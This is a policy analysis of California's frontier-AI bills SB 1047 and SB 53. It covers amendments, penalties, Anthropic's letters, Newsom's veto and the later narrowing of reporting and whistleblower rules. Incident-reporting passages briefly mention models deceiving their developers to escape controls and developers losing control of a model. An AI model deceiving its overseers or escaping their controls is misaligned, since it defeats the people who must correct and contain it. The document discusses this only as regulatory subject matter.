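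A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its safety and security protocol (SSP), whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the SSPs of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The comparison would help a judge who knew little about AI, but only a handful of companies would have had such models, so if they all skipped the same expensive test, none would look worse than the others. The bill partly guarded against this by making the factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still find all the developers careless.

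In SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*, Dane Grace, a manager at the cybersecurity company Brinqa, asked who would evaluate reasonable care and doubted that a government board could. Under the amended bill, a court would decide, though auditors would have to form a view every year before any case arose.

The change of standard did not apply to every part of the bill. The final text still banned the release of a model "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and the ban did not mention reasonable care. A developer that had taken every sensible precaution would therefore still have had to keep a dangerous model off the market. The ban's effect would have depended on how courts read "unreasonable". A judge might have decided that any risk remaining after reasonable care was reasonable, in which case the ban would have added almost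 nothing to the duty of reasonable care.

### The limit on penalties

The developer in the earlier example, with a $150 million model and a vague SSP, could have faced a $15 million penalty under the July text before anything went wrong. Under the amended text, it would face no such penalty unless the violation caused harm or created an imminent risk.

The amended penalty rule gave companies more protection than Anthropic had asked for. Even a company that published no safety and security protocol, ignored the one it had, or lied about it would pay no penalty based on its training costs until harm had occurred or was imminent.

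The state could still ask a court for an injunction. Under the August amendments, penalties required harm or an imminent risk and injunctions did not, the reverse of what the privacy committee had described in June. The overview by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, describes the new injunction rule as closer to existing California law, under which courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

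That standard would be hard to meet when the violation was a missing document. Even if the state met it, the court would order the company to do what the bill already required, and perhaps to pay the state's legal costs. A company that expected this would lose little by waiting for the lawsuit. Most of the bill's financial threat was gone, though public embarrassment or the company's auditor might still have persuaded it to comply.

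The bill allowed a penalty for any death, injury, theft or damage to property caused by a violation, even if the harm fell short of a catastrophe. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reported that the Attorney General could sue after a "catastrophic event", and Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, wrote that the state could seek injunctions only after an event. The bill's wording supports neither account. For example, if a developer ignored part of its SSP and attackers used its model to do $2 million of damage to a water company's systems, the penalty could reach the full 10 percent of computing costs, provided a court found that the violation had caused the damage.

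In this respect the amended bill was tougher than Anthropic's deterrence model, which imposed liability only for mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have let the state punish a careless developer after a small accident, before a large one happened, but that would not have helped if the first accident was enormous.

### The loss of a dedicated regulator

According to the overview, GovOps took over the FMD's three most important responsibilities: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The guidance power changed little. GovOps could still spell out "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' duties, and developers still had to consider that guidance. Much of Anthropic's objection to a state agency setting standards therefore applied to GovOps too.

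Most of what the amendments removed was routine supervision. Besides reviewing certifications and advising the Attorney General, the FMD would have published anonymised reports of safety incidents and issued guidance on which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency. It could also have charged developers fees to cover its costs. Under the final text, developers would have sent compliance statements and incident reports to the Attorney General, but the bill required nobody in government to review them regularly and provided no fees to pay for the work.

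A developer whose most capable model's weights were stolen would have reported the theft to a specialist agency under the June text, but to an office of lawyers under the final text. That office could hire technical experts but was not instructed to. This would have made the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had failed to change, less useful, since a fast report helps only if the recipient knows what to do with it.

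Private auditors would have done most of the technical checking instead. Developers would have hired these auditors themselves, giving the auditors a reason to be lenient in order to keep their clients. The binding audit rules and the penalties for misrepresentation were therefore important, because they replaced part of the supervision that the FMD would have provided. Publishing the redacted SSPs also helped, since outsiders could check them.

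### How much was Anthropic's doing

Scott Wiener told TechCrunch that he had addressed the "core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). He added that the amendments built on earlier changes he had made for open-source developers. A news report reposted as WebJosh's *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* described the concessions as an effort to appease critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google, and said that they also reflected some of Anthropic's suggestions.

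Wiener faced pressure from many sources that month. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, reported on 9 August that opposition in the previous week had come from a well-known computer scientist, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, and academic AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. The Chamber also led a coalition of business groups against the bill. The Appropriations Committee, whose formal task was to control spending, had its own reason to dislike the FMD.

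Others had already objected to several of the provisions that Anthropic criticised. Silicon Republic reported that in June the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 100 start-ups complained that the perjury penalty could send developers to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The Chamber's coalition had objected to the privacy committee about the bill's "harsh penalties", including potential criminal liability. Calvin attributed the removal of price schedules to feedback from start-ups and larger companies.

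Wiener had also promised the privacy committee in June that he would keep working on several parts of the bill, including enforcement, the board and the exception for public information. Anthropic had not asked for a larger board or a narrower exception, so those changes probably did not result from its letter. The June promise is weaker evidence that the enforcement changes were also independent of the letter. Wiener was willing to change the penalties a month before Anthropic wrote, but he did not say how, and the July text still allowed penalties before harm. He had also promised to expand whistleblower protection. Anthropic was asking him to do the opposite, which may explain why it got so little on that issue.

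It is not clear that even the "reasonable care" standard came from Anthropic. In its July letter, Anthropic criticised "reasonable assurance" and used "reasonable care" in its proposed liability clause, but its proposed amendments did not include replacing one with the other throughout the bill. The four factors for judging reasonable care closely resembled those the FMD was to use in its model jury instructions under the earlier version of the bill. The August amendments put them into the bill itself, as Anthropic wanted.

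Anthropic's influence is easier to see in the details. The final text contains the publication duty and a five-year retention period like the one in Anthropic's letter. The $10 million figure for fine-tuning was also in the letter, but this is weaker evidence of influence because it is a round number and open-source developers had their own reasons to want a threshold. The closest match is on testing, where the final text moved the requirement for reproducible detail from before training to the time of release. The overview gives almost the same reason for this change as the letter, that "it might not be possible to specify tests upfront".

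Anthropic's requests succeeded most often when others wanted the same changes. Requests with no obvious outside support, such as the 15-day deadline and a threshold that GovOps could only raise, mostly failed. This suggests that Anthropic added support for changes that were already likely and wrote some of the details. The evidence is incomplete because Wiener and the committee settled the amendments in private, and some requests may have had supporters who never published their views.

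Anthropic's requests probably also mattered more to Wiener than the same requests from most of the bill's critics would have, because Anthropic had said it might support an amended bill. The trade associations opposed SB 1047 outright, so he could not expect their support in return for a few amendments. Anthropic was also one of the few companies the bill would directly regulate, so if it stopped objecting, other developers would find it harder to claim that nobody could comply.

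### "Weakened" or "window dressing"

Zeff's headline said California had weakened the bill on Anthropic's advice, and he emphasised that the state would have less power over AI labs. Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the amendments "window dressing" that did not address the real criticisms of the bill, according to SC Media.

Zeff was right about the state's powers. The amendments removed the Attorney General's power to fine a developer solely for a bad safety and security protocol (SSP), and they eliminated the proposed agency that would have looked for bad SSPs. A company that would have paid a $15 million penalty for that alone would pay nothing under the amended bill.

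Casado had a better case on investors' objections. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that many start-ups already receive enough funding to train a $100 million model, and the amendments did not change that threshold. Critics also feared that developers of open models would be held responsible for what other people did with them, and the amendments limited that responsibility but did not remove it. Y Combinator wanted the people who misuse a model to be responsible, whereas the amended bill and Anthropic's proposal were both based on the idea that the developer should share responsibility.

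Eight Democrats in Congress wrote to Newsom on 15 August, objecting that SB 1047 focused on hypothetical mass casualties instead of present harms such as misinformation and deepfakes. They also called its requirements "premature", because no standard security frameworks for AI models yet existed. Four days later, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but that there were still "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Changing the penalties or the regulator could not meet that objection, because the amended bill still required developers to plan for catastrophes that had not happened, using tests that nobody had standardised.

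## Anthropic's August 2024 letter to the governor and the veto

Six days after the Appropriations Committee approved the amended SB 1047, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom about the bill. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) called the new text "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and judged that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". Amodei offered the letter to help Newsom decide, but did not ask him to sign the bill. He also included advice on regulating AI whether or not the bill became law.

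Mowshowitz objected to "halfway". In *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, he estimated that Anthropic had got at least 75 percent of what it wanted, weighting each request by how important it seemed. A simple count gives a result closer to Amodei's. Of the 17 requests compared earlier, legislators met eight, partly met four and refused five, which comes to 59 percent if a partial success counts as half. But that count weights the incident deadline the same as penalties before harm, and Anthropic plainly cared more about the penalties, so Mowshowitz's figure is probably the better guide to how far the bill had moved.

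### The case for the bill and the remaining worries

Amodei first liked the bill because it would make companies write safety and security protocols (SSPs) and be honest about them. Some companies still had no such plan, and others were vague about theirs. He wrote that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. He saw "very little downside" in requiring every large developer to have some SSP and letting each decide the details.

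Amodei also welcomed the liability provisions, which tied a developer's liability to the quality of its SSP, because a company that might have to defend its SSP in court would have a motive to study which safeguards reduce risk. In July, Anthropic had treated the immaturity of that research mainly as a reason for the state to hold back, but Amodei now also treated it as a reason to act.

Amodei's main worry was that the state could still use auditors to enforce its own view of safety before any harm occurred. GovOps would write both the auditors' rules and the optional guidance on SSPs, and auditors had to check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care. An auditor unsure what reasonable care meant might use the guidance as a checklist, making it mandatory in practice. Amodei did not expect this, but he thought the wording allowed it.

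He also worried that the Attorney General could seek injunctions over any part of the bill. He was also worried that legislators had refused several requests about identity checks for cloud customers, the deadline for reporting incidents, and whistleblower rules he considered open to abuse.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The Markup that in 2022 he had witnessed a breach of OpenAI's safety protocols when Microsoft deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it promptly. The narrower whistleblower rule Anthropic proposed in July might also have covered this case, because he was alleging that OpenAI had broken its own protocols.

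Most of these worries were about how officials might use the law. Amodei wrote that the burdens would probably be manageable if the executive branch was judicious. That was a fairly mild condition to put to Newsom, because GovOps was part of his administration, though the Attorney General is elected separately.

### Three elements and two dates

In the second half of the letter, Amodei described three elements that he considered essential to any law on frontier models:

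1. **Transparency.** The public and lawmakers should be able to check whether companies follow their safety plans and what their tests find.
2. **Incentives that make the plans effective.** Companies need a reason to adopt plans that would really prevent a catastrophe.
3. **Little collateral damage.** The rules should impose only the burdens needed to prevent catastrophic risks.

He warned that the first element, transparency, was not enough on its own, because companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". This warning matters for judging SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure.

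Amodei was more flexible about the second element than Anthropic had been in July, when liability was the core of its proposal. He still listed liability, but he also suggested regulating insurance, or creating private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes. He named third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable. That seems slightly inconsistent with his complaint about the bill's audits, although the complaint was more about GovOps and the auditors' instructions than about auditing itself.

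He blamed some of the opposition to SB 1047 on its supporters, who he said had "underrated" the problem of collateral damage "until very late in the process". Mowshowitz, one of those supporters, blamed a well-funded disinformation campaign by Andreessen Horowitz and others, most of whom he thought would have fought any bill. The amendments are a rough test of these explanations. They removed the price schedules, the perjury clause and the new regulator, yet few prominent opponents changed sides. In a coalition letter that September, CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, told Newsom it would be a mistake to think the amendments had significantly improved the bill. This supports Mowshowitz's explanation, though many opponents had publicly committed themselves by August, and a bill without those provisions in February might have met less resistance.

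In the letter, Amodei also estimated that serious misuse of AI in areas such as cyberattacks and biology might be possible "in as little as 1-3 years", or between August 2025 and August 2027. He thought prescriptive rules, like those that work for aircraft and cars, might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", or between August 2026 and August 2027. Both estimates are hard to refute because "as little as" describes how soon something might happen, not when it probably will.

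Together, the estimates imply that dangerous models might arrive a year or more before anyone knew enough to write detailed rules for them. Until then, the public would depend on plans that companies wrote for themselves and on the companies' fear of liability. Some readers who shared Amodei's concern about catastrophe found it hard to reconcile his timeline with Anthropic's resistance to enforcement before harm and to an agency that could have built government expertise. Others noticed that he wrote only about people misusing AI, although Anthropic had also warned in July of systems acting destructively on their own.

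### Where the other developers stood

OpenAI sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill on the same day. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but argued that the federal government should regulate them, because weapons of mass destruction are a national security matter and a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the SSPs and the state bodies that would enforce them only to say that federal agencies were better placed to do the work.

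Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that federal rules would be better in theory, but the two companies differed over what California should do in the meantime. Amodei doubted that Congress would act in time, while OpenAI pointed to three federal bills it supported. OpenAI said these bills would back the new US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research computing, and fund AI education. None of those measures would require a developer to have a safety plan. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI did support another California AI bill, AB 3211, on labelling AI-generated content, even though it too would have affected companies well beyond the state.

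Google told lawmakers that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, The Markup reported. Meta's objection was closer to Anthropic's. Meta executive Rob Sherman complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Anthropic had also said the standards did not exist yet, but concluded that companies should have to write their own plans in the meantime.

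Meta had more to lose, because it lets anyone download and modify its Llama models. Trazzi rejects many of the claims against the bill but accepts in *Things I Learned Making the SB 1047 Documentary* that its liability provisions would have discouraged such releases. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which work on open-source software, objected less strongly than Meta. In a letter to Wiener on 8 August, before the amendments, they supported the goal of responsible development but asked for changes to protect the open-source community (Mozilla, 2024).

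Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building frontier models, wrote on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. Accounts of Microsoft's position conflict. Trazzi says it did not oppose SB 1047, while The Markup grouped it with Google and Meta among the companies that had sent lawmakers lengthy letters. Either way, Anthropic and xAI were the exceptions among the leading developers in leaning toward support.

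### Was it an endorsement?

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, published the letter with the comment "This isn't an endorsement but rather a view of the costs and benefits". Many people still treated it as support. Campus Technology headlined its 2024 article *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, and after the veto Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) said that Anthropic had "cautiously supported" the bill. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, goes further and says that Anthropic dithered over an earlier version and then came out in support.

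Clark's description is the accurate one. A company that wants a governor to sign a bill normally says so, and legislators had not met the terms on which Anthropic had promised its support in July. Still, a reader who skipped the letter's opening paragraphs would probably take it for an endorsement, because Amodei described the bill's benefits as large and its burdens as manageable.

Trazzi reports that Anthropic took a middle position to please both its safety-conscious employees, who wanted it to support the bill, and Amazon, which was worried about the identity checks on cloud customers. He does not say who told him this. His account is plausible, because Amazon had invested in Anthropic and sells cloud computing, and Anthropic objected to those checks in both its letters. But Anthropic had given its own reason for that objection, the overlap with federal rules, and Amazon's concern would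 not explain Anthropic's objections to injunctions or the whistleblower rules.

People working on AI safety mostly welcomed the letter. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, said that Anthropic had "carefully explained the importance, urgency, and feasibility" of the bill. The journalist Garrison Lovely thought the letter might be a critical factor in the bill's survival, because a frontier developer was saying that the law would not be a disaster. Mowshowitz thanked Amodei and thought the details would have justified a full endorsement. But he was baffled that a company expecting such dangerous systems so soon would rely almost wholly on deterrence, no matter how irresponsibly a developer behaved.

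Even Anthropic's limited support for the bill drew a backlash. According to Mowshowitz, one opponent's call to boycott the company got more than 600,000 views. Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned Anthropic that its customers would notice "how decelerationist you are". The company had angered the start-ups it hoped to sell to, which is a reason to doubt some critics' view that the bill was an Anthropic plot to get ahead of its rivals.

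### Passage and veto

Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, the Assembly by 48–16 and the Senate by 30–9. Some reports, including Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, give the Assembly vote as 41–9, probably because they used a count taken before late votes came in. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. The Senate vote met that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short of the 54 required, and the legislature had not overridden a veto since 1979.

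Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that SB 1047 regulated models based on their cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

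| Subject | Newsom's veto message | Anthropic's August letter |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to cover | Objects to covering only the largest and most expensive | Accepts a focus on large developers that mostly exempts smaller ones |
| How people use a model | Objects that the bill ignores it | No objection |
| Adaptability | Rules must keep pace with the technology | Rules must adapt quickly, and the amended bill goes far enough to be worth its costs |
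| Acting before a catastrophe | Wants safety protocols and "proactive guardrails" | Wants compulsory SSPs, with little other enforcement before harm |
| Acting without Congress | May well be justified | Justified, because Congress will probably be too slow |
| Audits, injunctions, cloud customers, deadlines, whistleblowers | No objection | The main remaining concerns |

Newsom and Amodei both thought that the risks were real, that the science was young and that California might have to act alone, but they disagreed about this bill. Newsom raised none of the specific concerns in Amodei's letter, and Amodei did not object to the feature that Newsom criticised most. If anything, Newsom's call for proactive guardrails was further from the deterrence model than the amended bill was.

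Few people who followed the bill closely believed Newsom's explanation. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also by Mowshowitz, notes that the governor had recently made the opposite complaint. The law firm Covington & Burling recorded that on 17 September Newsom spoke of the bill's "outsized impact" and its possible chilling effect. Someone with that concern would not usually want the bill to cover more companies. His point about small models has some merit, because a model trained only on biological data might be dangerous even well below the bill's computing threshold. But that is a reason to add a second law, and the veto left both large and small models unregulated.

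White and Korte (2024) gave a more political explanation in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. California depends heavily on income tax from wealthy technology workers and investors. Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress had publicly opposed the bill, as had Ron Conway, an investor and longtime backer of Newsom, and a governor with presidential ambitions had reason not to offend such people. Newsom's spokesman rejected the idea that the governor had to be either a friend or an enemy of the industry, and noted that he had signed numerous other AI bills that month. According to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, Conway owned stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which complicates any account of the fight as Anthropic against its rivals.

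### Whether a firmer letter would have mattered

The outcome looked uncertain for several weeks after Amodei wrote. On the betting site Polymarket, the bill's chances stood at 46 percent until Newsom's remarks on 17 September, when they fell to 20 percent. Anthropic could have asked him to sign during that time, but when reporters asked for its view after the Assembly vote, it only referred them to the letter.

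It is hard to see which of Newsom's motives a firmer letter would have changed, though a plain endorsement would have been easier for supporters to use. Amodei's "we are not certain of this" gave Newsom a way to discount the one large developer that had studied the bill closely and found it workable. A firmer letter could have reassured him that a frontier laboratory could comply, but Amodei had already told him that the compliance burden was feasible. It could not have replaced lost donors or won over Pelosi. Musk's support did not save the bill, and neither did a poll that found Californians in favour by 62 percent to 25, using wording agreed between a group favourable to the bill and one of the bill's critics.

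Newsom had also signalled doubts since the spring, when he told an AI symposium that over-regulating could put California in "a perilous position". White and Korte called the veto one of his least surprising decisions of the year. A firmer letter would probably not have prevented the veto either, though this is uncertain because the odds were near even in mid-September.

Anthropic spoke more warmly of SB 1047 after the veto. Clark called the final version imperfect but "a promising first step" in a post that supporters of the bill circulated as an example of how to express disappointment with the veto. He described the core of the bill as requiring developers to produce meaningful safety policies, with "some way of checking they're following their own policies". He did not mention liability or any other incentive to make the policies effective, though Amodei had called such an incentive essential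 five weeks earlier. The post was short, and Clark may have meant "meaningful" to cover this.

Clark also welcomed Newsom's stated wish to find the right rules, and promised that Anthropic would work with industry, academia, government and safety groups on a consensus the following year. Newsom had already chosen people to lead the state's own effort, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and start-up founder who had publicly opposed SB 1047, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Teri Olle, whose organisation Economic Security California had backed the bill, told Politico she doubted that anything meaningful would come of the effort.

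## How SB 53 was written and narrowed in 2025

The experts Newsom chose after the veto formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li and Chayes led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Three weeks later Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on their recommendations, and by early September he and other legislators had removed several of its stricter parts.

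### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) reported that evidence of models helping novices with biological and other weapons had grown in the three months since its draft. Much of that evidence came from the developers. OpenAI expected its models to soon meaningfully help novices with known biological threats, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early warning threshold for cyberattacks.

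The working group endorsed no bill. It summed up its approach as "trust but verify", meaning that the state should draw on developers' knowledge of their own models but make sure outsiders can check their claims. The group based this partly on the history of tobacco companies, which suppressed research on smoking, and energy companies, which documented climate risks internally without independent assessment. Bommasani and colleagues did not accuse AI companies of similar motives, but they wrote that it was too early to tell whether the companies' public promises would lead to real accountability.

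The group recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and report harmful incidents to the government, that third parties evaluate models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. These measures partly address Anthropic's 2024 argument that the science was too immature for detailed rules. Bommasani and colleagues agreed that the science was immature, but they wanted laws that would produce the missing evidence. If companies publish their test results and report their failures, legislators will learn more than they would by waiting.

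According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the group did not seriously discuss liability, although its other recommendations largely mirrored policies Newsom had just vetoed. Wiener therefore had expert support for disclosure, but not for the legal incentive that Amodei had called essential in August 2024.

### The July expansion

Until July, SB 53 contained two of the less controversial parts of SB 1047: whistleblower protection and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed that version 37–0 in May, so the vote is weak evidence of support for the transparency rules that Wiener added later.

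Wiener announced the new rules on 9 July in a press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Large developers would have to publish their safety and security protocols (SSPs) and report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. He described this as writing the companies' voluntary promises into law and called the bill "a work in progress". The US Senate had just voted 99–1 to drop a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

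A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter. Its July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the amendments Wiener accepted. They added annual independent audits from 2030, penalties of up to $10 million, and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent dangers. They also lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. But one amendment narrowed the bill by exempting companies with annual revenue of $100 million or less. The committee noted that Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure when describing its own proposed transparency rules.

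An auditor would have checked only whether the company had followed its SSP and whether the SSP was clear enough to judge compliance, not whether the SSP itself was any good. The committee still thought audits were essential because companies assessing themselves, like students grading their own exams, couldn't be expected to be completely honest. It delayed the requirement until 2030 because there were few qualified auditors.

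### What the final law requires

The final text covers any "frontier developer," meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The San Francisco Public Press reported that, in practice, the full rules applied to five Bay Area companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

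The law follows a model from planning to use:

1. A large frontier developer publishes a frontier AI framework and must comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. The company reviews the framework every year and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.
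2. On releasing a new model, every frontier developer publishes a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far third parties took part. A developer can put all this in the system card it already publishes with a model.
3. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer sends OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.
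4. Any frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident reports it to OES within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
5. Frontier developers may not silence or punish employees in safety roles who report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally.
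6. A large developer that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

The law does not say what a framework's thresholds or safeguards must be. A company that sets a very high threshold for danger can comply as long as it describes the threshold and acts on it. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted plans, but the Public Press reported that SB 53 gives officials no power to review what a company has redacted.

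The penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to publish a short transparency report and report incidents, but it would not face the $1 million penalty if it did neither.

### What legislators removed

Legislators made the cuts in two stages. The bill left the Appropriations Committee's suspense file on 29 August without the audits and with a revenue threshold of $500 million. An Assembly floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shows that on 2 September the bill still let the Attorney General update its definitions and still gave contractors whistleblower protection. Legislators had removed both provisions by 5 September.

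The table compares the July text, including the privacy committee's amendments, with the version of 5 September. It draws on the committee's second analysis, dated 11 September.

| Subject | July text | 5 September text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the full rules | $100 million | $500 million |
| Frontier developers below the threshold | No transparency or reporting duties | Short transparency reports and incident reports |
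| Updating the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Department of Technology recommends changes to the legislature |
| Theft or alteration of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test | Always reportable | Reportable only if it materially increases catastrophic risk |
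| Model first reaches one of the developer's danger thresholds | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to OES |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors involved in managing catastrophic risk | Employees in safety roles only |
| False statements | Banned if materially false or misleading | Same, except for reasonable statements made in good faith |
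| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The changes to incident reporting probably matter most for safety. Under the July text, if hackers copied the weights of a company's most capable model, the company had to tell the state within 15 days, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the final text, it can wait until the theft causes an injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that someone with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. The July rule would have warned the state while it might still have prevented the harm.

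Removing property damage also left a gap in reporting. If a company lost control of a model and the model destroyed $900 million of property without hurting or deceiving anyone, the company would not have to report it. The damage would be below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, and the separate rule on loss of control now required an injury.

A less noticed edit narrowed the kinds of cyberattack the bill covered. The July text included models that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the final text includes only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. In the earlier example, attackers used a model's instructions to disable part of the electricity grid. That would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even if the damage had been $2 billion, because people were directing the attack. The definition still covers expert-level help with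 biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Whistleblower protection shrank for employees as well as contractors. Read literally, the July definition covered everyone who worked for a large developer. SB 53 now gives no special protection to an engineer who maintains computer clusters and learns that her employer has ignored its framework, because managing safety risks is not her job. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a breach of SB 53, but probably not if she reported a danger that broke no law. The committee pointed out that outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its flaws) had also lost protection.

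How much the loss of audits mattered is less clear. No audit would have happened before 2030, and the legislature could restore the requirement by then. However, the committee wanted to announce it early so that auditing firms had a reason to hire and train people. Transformer described the bill without audits as more "trust" than "verify". Without them, the state depends mostly on employees and the companies' own reports to learn that a company has broken its promises.

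Some changes made the bill stricter. Companies with little revenue gained duties that they did not have in July, and large developers now had to review their frameworks every year. The new threshold most helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, a group that did not include Anthropic. Those companies now faced the basic rules instead of the full ones.

The higher threshold also made SB 53 harder to reconcile with Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047, which was that it focused on the largest models. SB 53 used the same computing threshold as SB 1047 and also limited its main duties to companies with large revenues. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations pointed this out, and quoted the working group's warning that thresholds based on a developer's size could miss important companies such as DeepSeek. Newsom signed the bill anyway,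 which suggests that SB 1047's scope was not his main objection.

### The penalties

SB 1047 tied its penalties to computing costs. For a $100 million training run, the maximum for a first violation was

10% × $100 million = $10 million,

which is ten times SB 53's cap. For a later violation it was $30 million. The gap widens as models become more expensive, because SB 53's cap stays the same. On a $1 billion training run, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $100 million, a hundred times the SB 53 maximum. The smallest company that meets SB 53's revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2 percent of its annual revenue for a violation. In his veto message, Newsom had called for "severe consequences for bad actors", and it is hard to describe $1 million in that way for companies of this size.

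SB 53 is stricter than the amended SB 1047 in one respect, because it lets the state penalise a large developer for failing to publish a framework, or for ignoring it, even when no harm has occurred or is imminent. The amended SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, carried much larger penalties but in fewer situations. SB 53 therefore restored a little of the pre-harm enforcement that amendments had removed from SB 1047, though with penalties that a large developer could easily pay.

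The cut from $10 million to $1 million also affected fewer violations than it seems to. The July text had four maximums:

| Violation | July maximum | Final maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing and not dangerous | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing but not dangerous, or dangerous but unknowing | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
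| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The change lowered the maximum penalty only for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations, which weakened the bill where deterrence matters most. The maximum for minor violations rose. The trade associations complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a late document, but a court would be unlikely to impose that much because the final law ties each penalty to the severity of the violation.

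The Public Press calculated that a $1 million penalty for an event that kills 50 people comes to $20,000 per life. But the penalty is for breaking SB 53's rules, so a company that followed its framework, told the truth and reported the disaster on time would owe nothing under SB 53, however many people died. Victims would have to rely on existing liability law, though Transformer suggested that the published frameworks might help them, since a court could use these to decide what counts as reasonable care in the industry.

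### Who asked for the cuts

The available accounts name many participants but do not link them to particular edits. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic provided technical assistance and that Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. When the paper asked who was involved in individual edits and why, Wiener's office replied that it was "unable to answer these questions". Wiener said on 17 September that he could not recall many of the details.

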